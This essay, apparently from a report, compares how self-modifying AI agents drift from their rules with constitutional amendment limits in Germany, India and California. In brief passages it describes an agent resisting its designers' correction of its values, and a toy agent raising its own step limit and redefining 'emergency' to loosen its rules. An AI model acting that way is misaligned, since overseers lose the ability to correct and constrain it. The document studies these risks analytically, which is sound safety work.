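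An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but assumes that it will keep choosing as it does now, however it modifies itself. It sees no difference between a harmless modification and a ruinous one, so it may do itself serious harm by accident. The Gandhi who plans to take exactly five pills makes much the same mistake.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent is "realistic", meaning that it uses its current utility function and foresees how its modified self will act. Suppose the agent's current version acts optimally by the first utility function. Creating a successor that would act worse by that standard is always a worse option than staying as it is. The agent therefore chooses a successor that also acts optimally by the first utility function, and the same reasoning applies to that successor.

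Within the model, the result holds for any number of small steps. The first utility function constrains every later version, so a long chain of tiny changes can't escape that constraint any more easily than one big change can.

Gandhi's case falls outside the model, though, because Everitt and colleagues assume that self-modification has no direct effect on the world, whereas Gandhi gets a million dollars each time he modifies himself. If somebody pays for modifications, an agent can foresee all the consequences, judge them by its current values and still choose to change those values, as the Gandhi who stops at 96% does. An AI agent can be in the same position without being offered money, if people stop complaining when it loosens a rule.

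After the first change, the argument implies that Gandhi will protect the wrong values. 96%-Gandhi judges by his current utility function, which is now the 96% one, so he has the same reason to guard it that the original Gandhi had to guard his. Unless somebody paid him, he would have no wish to go back to 100%. Everitt and colleagues list a similar drawback, which is that a realistic agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it.

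The proof also assumes that the agent always makes the best available choice. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) analyzed the same model with a slightly imperfect agent. Suppose the agent can earn up to one point per step and values each step's points at 99% of the previous step's, so its whole future is worth at most 100 points. If its choices can fall short of the best available by up to 0.01 points, the worst-case loss from self-modification starts at 0.01 points and doubles about every 69 steps. By the 918th step, it can reach the full 100 points. Halving the possible shortfall in each choice delays this by only about 69 steps.

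Discounting makes this possible. A total loss 917 steps away counts for less than 0.01 points to the agent today, so a tiny lapse is enough for it to accept a modification that leads to that loss.

By contrast, the harm from errors of knowledge is bounded. If the agent always chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most two points out of 100, however long it runs, because it keeps protecting a goal that is nearly right. Tětek and colleagues find that the harm is also bounded for agents with slightly wrong beliefs about the world. On this account, an agent with slightly wrong values is safer over many steps than one with the right values and slightly unreliable judgement.

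These are worst cases, and a typical agent may do much better. The model also lets the agent make any modification at any time, which a step limit would forbid. Tětek and colleagues doubt that such a limit would help much in the long run, since an agent in a complex environment might, given enough time, turn a limited ability to modify itself into an almost unlimited one.

### A fence on the slope

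Alexander's remedy is a Schelling fence, a limit that Gandhi sets in advance. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an option that people settle on without discussion because it stands out, and a Schelling fence is such a point used as a boundary. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he didn't trust himself, he could give his dearest possessions to a friend, with orders to destroy them all if he took a sixth.

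One commenter objects that Gandhi, after taking the first pill, has no reason to honour the original Gandhi's commitment to stop at the line. Another replies that a commitment you can dishonour isn't much of a commitment. Both are right, and whether a later Gandhi stops at the line depends on what enforces the commitment.

The oath holds only if the pills don't change Gandhi's honesty. In the story they don't, because they affect only his reluctance to murder. But an agent that can amend all its rules could also amend the one about keeping promises.

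The friend is more reliable, but the stake has to be larger than the payment for one more pill. Suppose the possessions are worth three million dollars to Gandhi. 95%-Gandhi wouldn't give them up for a sixth pill, which pays one million, but he would for five more pills, which pay five million. The stake must therefore exceed everything a later self expects to gain beyond the fence, which could be as much as 95 million dollars. The friend also has to refuse to renegotiate with 95%-Gandhi.

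Alexander's other example suggests a reason to respect a fence even when nobody enforces it. He is playing a computer game and wants to be in bed by midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem worthwhile, and at 12:10, so do another ten. He can make himself stop at midnight if he sees the choice as between stopping then and having no credible stopping time, which probably means playing until morning.

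95%-Gandhi could reason the same way, because he doesn't want to become a murderer either. He will cross the 95% line if he thinks he can hold a new one at 90%, and otherwise he will stay where he is. Alexander admits that 95%-Gandhi will be "itching" to try this. A fence at every round number is therefore little better than none, because fences work only if they are further apart than any one Gandhi is willing to go.

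A fence can also settle where Gandhi first stops, which foresight leaves open when the series of pills has no end. A far-sighted Gandhi can work out that his stopping places must be six pills apart, but the first could come after any number of pills from zero to five. A line that stands out lets all his successors agree on the first stopping place.

One commenter says 95% isn't a Schelling point, because Gandhi picked the number himself and nobody else would have guessed it. It is more like a speed limit, an arbitrary figure that works because someone enforces it. Taking no pills stands out much more. Another commenter says Gandhi should refuse any change to his values that doesn't improve them by his present standards.

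*Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking* (2019) adds a practical worry, taken from an essay by Clayton Christensen, that people ignore their fences, or never build them, because they consider only the consequences of one more step. The post gives the example of a personal rule to stop work when it is time to collect the children. That time sometimes comes in the middle of writing code, and finishing the code can look like the better choice on any one afternoon. The short-sighted Gandhi likewise considers each pill on its own.

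### Slopes and sums

The pills work by changing the person who decides, but one step can lead to another in other ways. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, catalogues these ways for law and politics. He defines a slippery slope as any situation where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will later make a decision you oppose. In Gandhi's case, the others are his later selves. Volokh asks whether those others are likely to draw a line, not just whether a sensible line exists.

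He thinks slopes would be rare if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time for politics and had simple preferences. A policy that was unpopular before the first step would then be just as unpopular after it. His mechanisms are ways in which real people depart from this, and he illustrates them with the fear that registering guns will lead to confiscating them. At least three could also affect an agent that amends its rules:

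- Registration may change attitudes, so that people come to see owning a gun as a privilege that the government grants. Gandhi's pills do this directly. The payment agent might come to treat its privacy rule as a mere default after reading it every day with ten exceptions attached.
- People may tolerate registration because it seems too small to fight over, and then tolerate the next small measure too. A step limit could make this worse, since it guarantees that every proposal a reviewer sees will look minor.
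- Registration may lower the cost of the next step, because the government then knows whose houses to search. To let the auditor see customer records, the payment agent might have to build a tool for exporting them. After that, letting a marketing firm see them takes one line.

Volokh finds the lowered-cost mechanism fairly plausible for guns and the other two much less so. This matters for AI agents because a lowered cost can start a slippery slope even if nobody's values have changed.

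Some series do harm without any step leading to the next. The philosopher David Enoch separates these "salami" cases from slippery slopes, as Hostovsky Brandes and Roznai (2025) explain in *When the First Brick falls of the Fortress of Democracy*, an article about how courts should treat gradual attacks on democracy. Enoch's example is smoking. Assume that the third cigarette of the day doesn't cause the fourth, and that each does the same small amount of damage. There is then no slope, and no cigarette is worse than any other. But a smoker who excuses one cigarette because its harm is negligible has to accept the same excuse for the next, and ends up with the whole habit. Enoch concludes that it is irrational to judge a single cigarette while ignoring the total. (Real cigarettes are addictive, so they are a slope as well.)

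Whether an agent's amendments make further amendments easier or only add up depends largely on who judges them. If the payment agent consults its current rule file when deciding whether to edit that file, each exception can make the next one easier to accept. If an engineer with settled views approves the edits one by one, and no edit makes the next one easier, the exceptions only add up.

When small steps simply add up, the remedy is to limit the total. A smoker can set a weekly maximum without refusing the first cigarette or finding one that is special. For an agent, the equivalent is an anchor, a drift budget or aggregate review. Somebody has to decide when the count begins and whether it includes amendments that are planned but not yet made, and Hostovsky Brandes and Roznai regard both as hard questions for a court. But when steps only add up, taking an early one doesn't weaken anyone's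 ability to stop later.

On a slippery slope, a limit on the number of changes works only if the changes don't affect whoever enforces it. If Gandhi has a budget of five pills and controls the budget, 95%-Gandhi will grant himself five more. The remedy has to take effect before the enforcer's views shift, or be outside the changed enforcer's control, like the possessions held by the friend. If the problem is that one step makes the next easier, the remedy is to make the next step harder again, for instance by deleting the export tool after each audit.

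Volokh suggests a presumption against even small steps in some areas, which only a very large benefit could overcome. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, another legal study of slopes, also discusses presumptions, along with supermajority requirements and constitutional constraints. A presumption blocks good changes as well as bad ones, and people may find it hard to apply sensibly. Enoch (2001), in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments, You're on a Very Slippery Slope*, points out that slope arguments assume we are bad at sticking to distinctions. If we are, we will also be bad at telling good slope arguments from bad ones, and may slide into using them against everything.

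Volokh also sees a way to keep the useful small steps. People who trust a constitutional right to speak, or to own a gun, can vote for minor restrictions on it with less fear of where they will lead. Similarly, if Gandhi had an absolute bar on killing that no pill could weaken, he could take the five million dollars without trusting 95%-Gandhi to stop.

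## Germany and India: a protected core and the exceptions around it

Germany and India have both tried to give their constitutions a core that no amendment can weaken. The German constitution lists principles that no amendment may touch, and India's Supreme Court has ruled that Parliament may not destroy the constitution's "basic structure". If such a core holds, it is an invariant, like the toy agent's ban on any action above 5% or the absolute bar on killing that Gandhi lacked. Both countries have also spent decades adding exceptions to the rights around the core, so there is a long record of which changes it prevented and which it allowed.

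### Exceptions that left the text alone

Germany's protected core is a response to the Weimar Republic of 1919 to 1933. The Weimar constitution let the Reichstag, the national parliament, amend it by a two-thirds vote. Politicians and most lawyers concluded that the same majority could also pass a law that contradicted the constitution without changing the constitution's text. They reasoned that a majority able to rewrite a right could also make a single exception to it.

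The exceptions began small. In 1920, after dozens of people died at a demonstration outside the Reichstag, parliament banned open-air gatherings around the building, although Article 123 guaranteed the right to assemble. In October 1923, as the currency collapsed, parliament let the government issue economic and social rules by decree, even where they departed from basic rights, although Article 68 reserved lawmaking to the Reichstag. This exception was much wider, but it would lapse at the end of March 1924, or earlier if the governing coalition changed, which it did within weeks.

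The Enabling Act of March 1933 took the same legal form. It let Hitler's government pass laws by itself for four years, including laws that departed from the constitution. The Reichstag approved it by 444 votes to 94, after the government had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding. The government's laws could not alter the Reichstag or the Reichsrat (the chamber of the states) as institutions, so the act had a small protected core. In January 1934, a Reichstag elected from a single Nazi list gave the government power to make new constitutional law. About two weeks later the government abolished the Reichsrat, although the Weimar constitution was never formally repealed.

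The small exceptions don't fully explain the large one. The 1933 act was an enormous step, and the government used threats and arrests to pass it, so a step limit might well have prohibited it without stopping it. But the earlier exceptions had made it familiar for parliament to give up a right without deleting it from the constitution. East Germany's rulers used the same reasoning in the 1950s, when they defended unconstitutional laws on the ground that parliament had passed them unanimously.

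### The two replies of 1949

West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, has a separate rule for each half of this problem. Article 79(1) requires an amendment to expressly change or add to the text, so anyone who reads the Basic Law can find every exception to it. (In 1954 parliament added an exception for certain peace and defence treaties, which need only a short clause confirming that the Basic Law permits them.) Article 79(1) makes drift visible but doesn't limit how far the text can change.

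Article 79(3) rules out any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' basic role in making laws, or "the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20". Article 1 protects human dignity. Article 20 provides for democracy and the separation of powers, and binds officials and judges to the law. Lawyers call Article 79(3) the eternity clause. According to the French Senate's *Constitutional Core Areas and European Law*, its original purpose was to prevent the return of a totalitarian regime. Graser describes it as one of several locks, along with a strong constitutional court and the need for a qualified majority in both chambers.

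Most German lawyers read the eternity clause as protecting itself, although it doesn't list itself among the things it protects. Otherwise, parliament could repeal the clause first and then amend whatever it liked, as some lawyers think the United States could do with the states' equal vote in the Senate. There is one lawful way around the clause, because under Article 146 the Basic Law will cease to apply when the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

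### The wiretapping case

The court's first major case on the clause concerned a narrow exception. Article 10 protects the secrecy of letters and telephone calls, and from the start it allowed restrictions by statute. The Western Allies had kept a right to monitor West German communications until German law gave German authorities the necessary powers. In 1968 parliament therefore added a sentence to Article 10 on surveillance that served to protect the democratic order or the security of the state. A statute could now keep such surveillance secret from the person concerned, even afterwards, and could replace court review with review by a body that parliament appointed. The statute that followed barred officials from ever telling targets that they had been monitored.

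The state of Hesse and a group of judges and lawyers challenged the change. They argued that a person who never learns of the surveillance can't defend himself, and that the state then treats him as a mere object, contrary to human dignity. They also argued that Article 20 guarantees access to a court.

In its *Wiretapping Judgment* (1970), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment by five votes to three. The majority held that the eternity clause forbids parliament to abandon the listed principles but lets it modify them in ways that fit the system. On this reading, an amendment leaves a principle untouched if parliament respects the principle in general and departs from it only in a special situation, for plainly relevant reasons. The majority also found that the principles in Article 20 don't include the right to the fullest possible access to courts, and that surveillance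 violates dignity only if it expresses contempt for a person's worth as a human being.

The five judges then interpreted the exception more narrowly than its wording, requiring concrete suspicion, a review body as independent and effective as a court, and that the target be told afterwards whenever that would do no harm. They struck down the statute's blanket ban on telling targets. The European Court of Human Rights' *Klaas ua gegen Deutschland* (1978) notes that German authorities had to apply the statute in this narrower form from then on.

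Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970) dissented. According to the newspaper Jungle World, they were the first judges of the court to use a new right to publish a separate opinion. They first objected that the majority had saved the amendment by reinterpreting it. They said an amendment should be judged under the clause by all the power it gives parliament, and parliament had plainly meant to allow permanent secrecy and to keep the courts out. In their view, the majority was doing the legislature's job by giving the sentence a different meaning.

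The dissenters' second objection was that the majority had defined the eternity clause's purpose far too narrowly, as a barrier against using the amendment procedure to abolish the constitutional order and legalise a totalitarian regime. They thought it obvious that the Basic Law forbids another Enabling Act. They pointed to the clause's verb, *berühren*, which means to touch or affect and is much weaker than "abolish". In their view, an amendment touches a principle if it disregards it, wholly or in part, in even one area of a person's freedom. They wrote that the basic elements of the constitution also need protection against gradual decay, which could set in if parliament had to respect them only in general.

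They said the reasoning behind the 1968 exception could also justify harsher interrogation in security cases, secret searches of homes, hidden microphones with no recourse to a court, and detention reviewed by a parliamentary committee instead of a judge. They thought the danger was probably not great in the democracy they knew, but nobody could say what would follow this first step, so they argued that the clause should apply at the beginning of such a series and not only at the end.

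The two readings give very different results over many amendments. The majority compared the amendment with the principle itself, rather than with the previous version of Article 10, so the standard stays fixed as amendments accumulate. But almost any single exception leaves a principle respected "in general". If the toy agent's exceptions don't overlap, its rule still applies to 99.5% of cases after the first and to half of them after the hundredth. The majority didn't say when a principle stops being respected in general, or whether a court should count earlier exceptions along with the new one. Under the dissenters' test, the first exception already fails, so exceptions can't accumulate. But parliament then couldn't make even a narrow, well-guarded exception that most people would accept, and the judges' reading of two short articles would prevent changes to much of the rest of the constitution.

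### From telephones to living rooms

The surveillance power grew after 1970, though mostly through changes that the dissenters' test would not have covered. In 1994, parliament passed a statute that let the foreign intelligence service scan international calls on a large scale but left the text of Article 10 unchanged. The Independent reported after the court's 1999 ruling that the secret services could now routinely listen to anyone's international calls, as long as they didn't pass their findings to the local police. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 14 July 1999* (1999) required proportionate limits on sharing the data, but the power now extended far beyond the individual suspects whom the judges had in mind in 1970.

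One of the dissenters' predictions came partly true in 1998. Article 13 makes the home inviolable, and parliament amended it to let the police bug homes when investigating especially serious crimes. The amendment was milder than the dissenters had feared. It allows bugging only as a last resort, requires suspicion based on specific facts, and normally requires an order from three judges.

In *1 BvR 2378/98; 1 BvR 1084/99* (2004), the court again upheld the amendment. It called the eternity clause "an exceptional provision which must be narrowly construed" and said that parliament may limit or even abolish basic rights, provided it leaves the principles in Articles 1 and 20 alone. But it also held that those principles protect a core of private life that no public interest can outweigh. If the police hear something within this core, they must stop listening and erase the recording. The court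 found the bugging statute partly unconstitutional because it lacked adequate safeguards of this kind and covered some crimes that were not serious enough, and it gave parliament until June 2005 to repair the statute.

Jaeger and Hohmann-Dennhardt, two of the judges, thought the amendment itself was void. They argued that nobody outside a home can tell whether the people inside are discussing something intimate, so the police have to listen to find out. By then the police may already have entered the area the clause is supposed to protect. The rule that they must stop and erase the recording applies only after the intrusion.

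In both cases, the court let the exception into the constitution and then cut back the statute that used it. It still reviews statutes closely. In *1 BvR 180/23* (2025), it held that a law letting officials both secretly search someone's device and capture ongoing communications must satisfy Article 10 as well as a separate right that protects computer systems. This scrutiny has kept the exceptions narrower in practice than the text allows, so the protection depends on judges continuing to read each new statute strictly.

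Parliament added another exception in 2017, to the equal treatment of political parties. The court had declined to ban a neo-Nazi party, the NPD, because it was too weak to achieve its aims (Suteu, 2024, *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy*). Parliament then amended Article 21 so that the court could take public funding away from such parties. Some lawyers argued that this breached the democratic principle in Article 20. The court disagreed in January 2024 and cut off the party's funding for six years.

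In the Basic Law's first seventy-five years, parliament amended it more than sixty times and the court never struck down an amendment. The clause may have deterred politicians from proposing anything that would violate it, or the court may have read the clause so narrowly that only a move to dictatorship would violate it. The surveillance cases slightly favour the second explanation, because the judges had real doubts about the amendments and still upheld them. They don't rule out the first, because nobody can count the amendments that ministers dropped on legal advice.

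### India's unwritten core

The Indian constitution of 1950 has no eternity clause. Article 368 lets Parliament amend it, in most cases by a two-thirds vote of the members present in each house. For some subjects, half of the states must also agree. Part III lists the citizens' fundamental rights, which at first included a right to property. Landlords soon invoked that right in court to stop the government from taking over their estates for land reform. From 1951, Parliament answered unwelcome rulings by amending the constitution, and the judges had to decide whether its power to amend had any limits.

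In *Golak Nath* (1967), India's Supreme Court held for the first time, by six votes to five, that Parliament could not amend the constitution to take away or reduce any fundamental right. The ruling applied only to future amendments, so earlier ones that had weakened the right to property survived. It created a very large core, which protected a landlord's right to compensation as strongly as freedom of speech. The court then blocked the government's plans to nationalise banks and to end payments to former princes. Parliament responded with the 24th Amendment, which declared that Parliament could amend any part of the constitution.

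Thirteen judges, the largest bench ever to decide a case in India, reconsidered the question in *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973). As The India Forum's *'Basic Structure'* (2023) recounts, the government had a strong textual argument, because India's constitution did not list anything as unamendable, while those of Germany and other countries did. Seven judges nevertheless found a limit, for different reasons. Some relied on the Preamble, which sets out the constitution's aims. Khanna and Reddy relied on the meaning of the word "amend". They reasoned that an amended constitution must keep its identity, so a change that destroys that identity is a replacement.

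The idea had come partly from Germany. In a 1965 lecture in Benares, the German lawyer Dietrich Conrad, who had the fall of Weimar in mind, argued that every power to amend has implied limits. The India Forum notes the irony that Conrad drew on Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party and wrote legal opinions defending Hitler's break with the Weimar constitution.

*Kesavananda* replaced *Golak Nath*'s large, clear core with a smaller and vaguer one. Parliament could now amend any article, including the fundamental rights, as long as it didn't damage the basic structure. The judges gave examples such as democracy, secularism, federalism and the separation of powers, but said the list was open.

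### A limit that protects itself

The government's response showed how a determined majority can attack such a limit. Within two days of the judgment, it passed over three senior judges who had been in the majority, Shelat, Hegde and Grover, and chose a dissenter, A. N. Ray, as the next chief justice. In 1975, after a court had found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice, the 39th Amendment barred the courts from reviewing the prime minister's election. The Supreme Court struck down that provision. Ray then assembled another thirteen-judge bench to reconsider *Kesavananda*, but dissolved it after two days of argument.

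The most direct attack came in 1976, during the Emergency, when Indira Gandhi's government had suspended many civil liberties and jailed its opponents. The 42nd Amendment changed fifty-seven provisions of the constitution, more than any other amendment, according to *Assessing Constitutional Amendments* (2026). Under one of its clauses, no court could question an amendment on any ground, and under another, Parliament's power to amend had no limit.

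In *Minerva Mills* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down both clauses. *Kesavananda* had established that Parliament's power to amend was limited. The Court reasoned that if Parliament could use that power to remove the limit, the power would never have been limited. The limit was therefore part of the basic structure, and Parliament could not use its limited power to make that power unlimited.

This blocks what the toy agent did, which was to raise its step limit through changes that the limit allowed. The agent raised its limit gradually, whereas the Indian Parliament tried to remove its own in a single step. In principle, *Minerva Mills* would also cover gradual increases, because the court asks whether the power remains limited, not how fast it is growing. It is less certain that judges would notice a gradual increase soon enough.

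The Indian limit is also harder to delete than a single clause would be. Sinha (2023), in *Constitutional Ecdysis*, reports an argument by the legal scholar Sudhir Krishnaswamy that the doctrine rests on many provisions, so changing any one of them would be futile. An amendment that changed them all would damage the basic structure and so fail. But the doctrine exists only in judgments, so Ray's bench could have removed the limit without an amendment by overruling *Kesavananda*.

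### The Ninth Schedule

While the judges and Parliament fought over the core, an exception to the fundamental rights was growing. In 1951, the First Amendment added a list of laws called the Ninth Schedule to the constitution. Courts could not strike down a law on the list for violating fundamental rights, and a law they had already struck down came back into force once Parliament added it. The list began with thirteen laws and was meant to protect land reform from lawsuits by landlords.

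Parliament could lengthen the list by an ordinary constitutional amendment, and adding a law left the text of the fundamental rights unchanged. The last entry was number 64 by 1964, number 188 by 1976 and, after eleven amendments, number 284 by 1995. Only 282 laws were then in force, because Parliament had removed three entries and inserted one as number 257A. The India Forum gives the same starting and final figures, thirteen and 284.

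The Ninth Schedule also came to cover more subjects. Parliament added a law in 1975 that let the government detain people without trial, and another in 1976 that let it censor publications. A new government removed both after the Emergency. Entry 257A, added in 1994, is a Tamil Nadu law that reserves 69% of college places and state jobs for disadvantaged groups. People can defend that law on its merits, but it has nothing to do with land.

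Adding a few laws to a list of a hundred is a small change from the previous version, but the list had grown more than twentyfold from the thirteen laws of 1951. Even the first version was a big change in constitutional protection for some people, because a citizen harmed by a listed law could no longer rely on any fundamental right against it.

In *I.R. Coelho* (2007), nine judges brought most of the list back under review. Building on a 1981 ruling, they held that anyone could challenge a law that Parliament had added to the list after 24 April 1973, the date of *Kesavananda*. A court first asks whether the law infringes a fundamental right and how badly, and then whether the infringement damages the basic structure. The judges noted that the schedule was meant for land reform and that unchecked additions had made control necessary. They also said that whenever Parliament improperly increased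 its own power, the increase could be incompatible with the basic structure.

By the schedule's numbering, this opened 216 of the 282 laws to challenge and left the other 66 fully immune. The ruling didn't cancel any law by itself, since someone has to bring a case and win it. But it removed the reason for adding more laws to the schedule, because being listed no longer guarantees protection.

### Who decides what the core means

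The most common complaint about the Indian doctrine is that nobody can say in advance what the basic structure contains. The judges in 1973 gave overlapping lists of its features, and later benches have added to them. A legislature can't plan around a limit that it learns about only when it loses a case. The India Forum replies by asking critics which feature they would give up, such as free elections, equality or an independent judiciary. That is a fair answer to politicians who dislike the whole doctrine, but it doesn't help with hard cases, where everyone supports judicial independence but disagrees about what it requires.

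A better complaint is that the doctrine gives power to the judges who apply it. *Assessing Constitutional Amendments* lists six amendments that the Supreme Court has struck down, wholly or partly, for reasons of substance, and all six affected the power of the judiciary. The most contested was the 99th, which would have set up a commission to choose senior judges, with some members from outside the judiciary. The court struck it down in 2015, which left appointments largely to the collegium, a group of the court's own most senior judges.

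The constitution of 1950 didn't provide for a collegium. It required the president to consult judges, and in 1993 the Supreme Court turned consultation into something close to a veto. So the judges had changed who appoints judges by interpreting the text, and they then used the basic structure to stop Parliament from changing it again. In this report's terms, the anchor moved between 1950 and 2015, and the judges who moved it also measured other changes against it. The judges' defenders can point to 1973, when the government rewarded a judge who had voted its way. If governments choose the judges, a protected core may last only until enough of its supporters retire. The worries about judges and about governments both seem logically sound to me, and each way of appointing judges leaves at least one of them unresolved.

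Germany long had a similar gap. Until December 2024, an ordinary law could have changed the number of judges on the Federal Constitutional Court or the length of their terms. Parliament then wrote these rules into the Basic Law, so changing them now takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

A provision's meaning can also change while its words stay the same. Sinha's main example is Article 21 of the Indian constitution, which lets the state take away life or liberty by a "procedure established by law". For decades this meant any procedure a legislature had enacted, but since a 1978 ruling the procedure must also withstand constitutional scrutiny. Most people would call that an improvement, but Sinha warns that core provisions can shift in the same way, and no rule about amendments applies when they do.

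### Change without amendment

The legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan made the most serious case that a protected core can miss the real danger, in *Killing a Constitution with a Thousand Cuts* (2020). He found that Narendra Modi's government, in its first term from 2014 to 2019, undermined its accountability to voters and the opposition, to institutions such as the courts, and to the press, universities and civil society. Unlike Indira Gandhi in the 1970s, it did not attack these checks directly. It took small, subtle steps that together were systematic. For example, it passed contested measures as money bills, which the upper house can only delay.

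Hardly any of this required a constitutional amendment, so the basic structure doctrine rarely applied. Each step had an ordinary justification, such as efficiency, and a court reviewing it alone might reasonably have allowed it. Khaitan's conclusion depends on his judgement that the steps belong together, which the government's supporters would dispute. But his argument about method doesn't depend on whether he is right about Modi. Protecting a constitution's core only from amendments doesn't stop a government from undermining it by other means.

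A changed definition helped end Kashmir's autonomy in 2019. Article 370 allowed the president to end that autonomy only on the recommendation of the state's constituent assembly, which had dissolved in the 1950s. A presidential order changed the constitution's interpretation clause so that "constituent assembly" would mean the state's legislative assembly. The state was under direct rule, so the national Parliament could act in that assembly's place. The toy agent similarly widened the meaning of "emergency". In December 2023 the Supreme Court rejected the redefinition as an improper way to amend Article 370, but upheld the end of autonomy on other grounds.

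Defenders of the doctrine reply that it was never the only safeguard. The India Forum notes that the rights to equality, freedom and life also protect people against ordinary laws. In February 2024 the Supreme Court used this ordinary review to strike down electoral bonds, a scheme for anonymous donations to political parties. By then parties had been collecting money through the scheme for about six years, and the court couldn't rerun the elections it had helped fund.

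A stricter core would not necessarily have done better, because a core can itself be used against political opponents. Suteu cites a count of twenty-seven party bans in Turkey between 1961 and 2019, mostly of Kurdish parties and parties that promoted political Islam, on the ground that they threatened the country's unamendable unity or secularism. She doubts that unamendable clauses are the answer to democratic decline, though she also reports calls for courts to consider the cumulative effect of amendments.

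The amendments that Indian judges blocked under the protected core were easy to recognise, because each took power from the judges in a single text that a court could compare with a single principle. German judges have faced no amendment as blatant as the 42nd, and they upheld the narrower ones. The changes that the core did not prevent in either country were spread over many laws, made through statutes and appointments, or made by the judges themselves. Even the Ninth Schedule, a list of laws that anyone could read and count, did not come back under review for fifty-six years, and its first sixty-six laws are still exempt.

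## California and Colombia: amendment allowed, replacement forbidden

California mostly limits the size of a constitutional change, whereas Germany and India protect particular principles from any amendment, however small. California's voters may amend the state constitution by initiative, a ballot measure that citizens propose, but they may not use an initiative to "revise" it. This is the closest legal analogue to letting an agent make small changes to its own rules while requiring someone else's agreement for large ones.

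In California, an initiative amendment needs signatures equal to 8% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and then a simple majority of voters. A revision also needs a simple majority of voters, but it must be proposed by two-thirds of each house of the Legislature or by a constitutional convention. No subject is off limits if the change goes through the right procedure. Dinan (2020), in *The Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment Doctrine in the American States*, found that state courts across the country have required a different procedure for some changes, but have not struck down an amendment because its subject was implicitly beyond amendment.

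Californians often use the easy procedure. In *Strauss v. Horton* (2009), the California Supreme Court counted more than 500 amendments since 1879, many times the US Constitution's total. California is therefore a good place to check whether small lawful steps can remake a constitution.

### Two ways to be too big

California's constitution doesn't define "revision", so judges had to decide what counts as one. They use two tests, and a measure that fails either is a revision. The quantitative test depends on how much of the text changes, like a cap on edits for an AI agent. The qualitative test depends on how far the measure changes the state's "basic governmental plan".

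The quantitative test comes from *McFadden v. Jordan* (1948). A proposed measure would have added about 21,000 words to a constitution of about 55,000 and repealed or substantially altered at least 15 of the 25 articles. The measure's subjects included pensions, gambling, margarine, naturopathy and surface mining. Its backers argued that anything less than a total change was an amendment. The judges disagreed and kept it off the ballot, but they didn't say how much text would have been acceptable.

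Within months, voters adopted a rule that an initiative may cover only one subject. Few measures are now long enough to fail the quantitative test. But the single-subject rule doesn't stop anyone from proposing the same changes separately. For example, an initiative containing only the margarine provisions of the twelve-section "ham and eggs" measure would hardly have counted as a revision.

The court set out the qualitative test in *Amador Valley* (1978), a challenge to Proposition 13. The initiative, about 400 words long, capped property taxes, required a two-thirds vote of the Legislature to raise state taxes, and required two-thirds of local voters to approve taxes for special purposes. Opponents said it would end local self-government and replace representative government with direct democracy. The court agreed that the changes were substantial but upheld them because they stayed within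 the field of taxation. It added that a very short measure could still be a revision, such as one that gave all judicial power to the Legislature.

In *Raven v. Deukmejian* (1990), the court found a measure of roughly that kind. Part of Proposition 115 listed twelve rights of criminal defendants, including the right to a lawyer and protection from unreasonable searches, and barred California's judges from reading them as giving defendants more protection than the US Constitution does. The court held that this would in practice give the US Supreme Court the power to interpret those rights. It struck down that part and left the rest of Proposition 115 in force.

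Voters might have been able to make the same change through smaller initiatives. The court contrasted Proposition 115 with two earlier initiatives, which it had upheld because each dealt with an isolated matter. One restored the death penalty, and the other largely ended the state's own rule against using illegally obtained evidence. In the second case, the court had even said that voters could repeal the whole protection against unreasonable searches by amendment. So twelve initiatives, each tying one right to federal law, might all have counted as amendments. A court might have noticed the pattern before the twelfth, but neither test clearly required it to look for one.

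### One measure at a time

In May 2008 the California Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry. That November, voters adopted Proposition 8, a fourteen-word addition to the state constitution that limited marriage to a man and a woman. The challengers in *Strauss v. Horton* argued that if this counted as an amendment, a majority could keep adding exceptions until unpopular minorities had no constitutional rights left.

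The California Supreme Court refused to consider what later amendments might do. It said that Proposition 8 took away only the name "marriage" and left same-sex couples the right to an officially recognised family relationship with the same substantive benefits. In its view, a "narrowly drawn exception" to a general principle is not a revision. It pointed out that when it upheld the death penalty, it hadn't asked whether voters might next permit torture. If judges took into account every amendment that could conceivably follow, almost any amendment would be a revision.

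That is a good reason not to block a small change because of imagined later ones, but it isn't a reason to ignore earlier changes, which are on the record. The court did look at earlier changes, but it used them to support Proposition 8. The challengers had called the measure unprecedented, so the court listed earlier amendments that had reduced the rights of minorities without being challenged as revisions, and each of these exceptions made the new one look more ordinary.

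One amendment on the list, from 1894, took the vote away from everyone who wasn't literate in English. Voters decide on amendments, so this changed who could amend the constitution. That makes it a structural change, even though it could be mistaken for a narrow exception. It lasted until 1970, when the court struck it down under the federal constitution.

The ruling also narrowed the qualitative test. The majority held that a measure counts as a revision under that test only if it changes the structure of government or the basic powers of its branches. Weakening a right isn't enough, however important the right is. Justice Werdegar agreed with the result but objected to this reasoning. An earlier ruling had said that a revision "includes" a change of structure, and she accused the majority of treating that one example as the whole definition. SCOCAblog's *The basic structure analysis for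 initiative amendments* gives the example of an initiative that deletes every guarantee of due process, meaning fair legal procedure. Under the majority's test, the court would probably have to call it an amendment.

The easy procedure also makes mistakes easier to reverse. Voters removed Proposition 8 from the constitution in 2024, after federal courts had ended its effect in 2013.

### Half a century of tax initiatives

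The best evidence about accumulation in California comes from a series of initiatives on tax, spending and the Legislature itself:

- Proposition 13 (1978) capped property taxes and made it harder to raise other taxes.
- Proposition 4 (1979) limited government spending per person to its 1978–79 level, with adjustments.
- Proposition 140 (1990) limited members of the Assembly to three two-year terms and senators to two four-year terms, and cut the Legislature's own budget by at least a fifth.
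- Proposition 218 (1996) required voters to approve all local taxes.
- Proposition 26 (2010) widened the definition of a tax, so that more charges needed a two-thirds vote in the Legislature or the approval of local voters.

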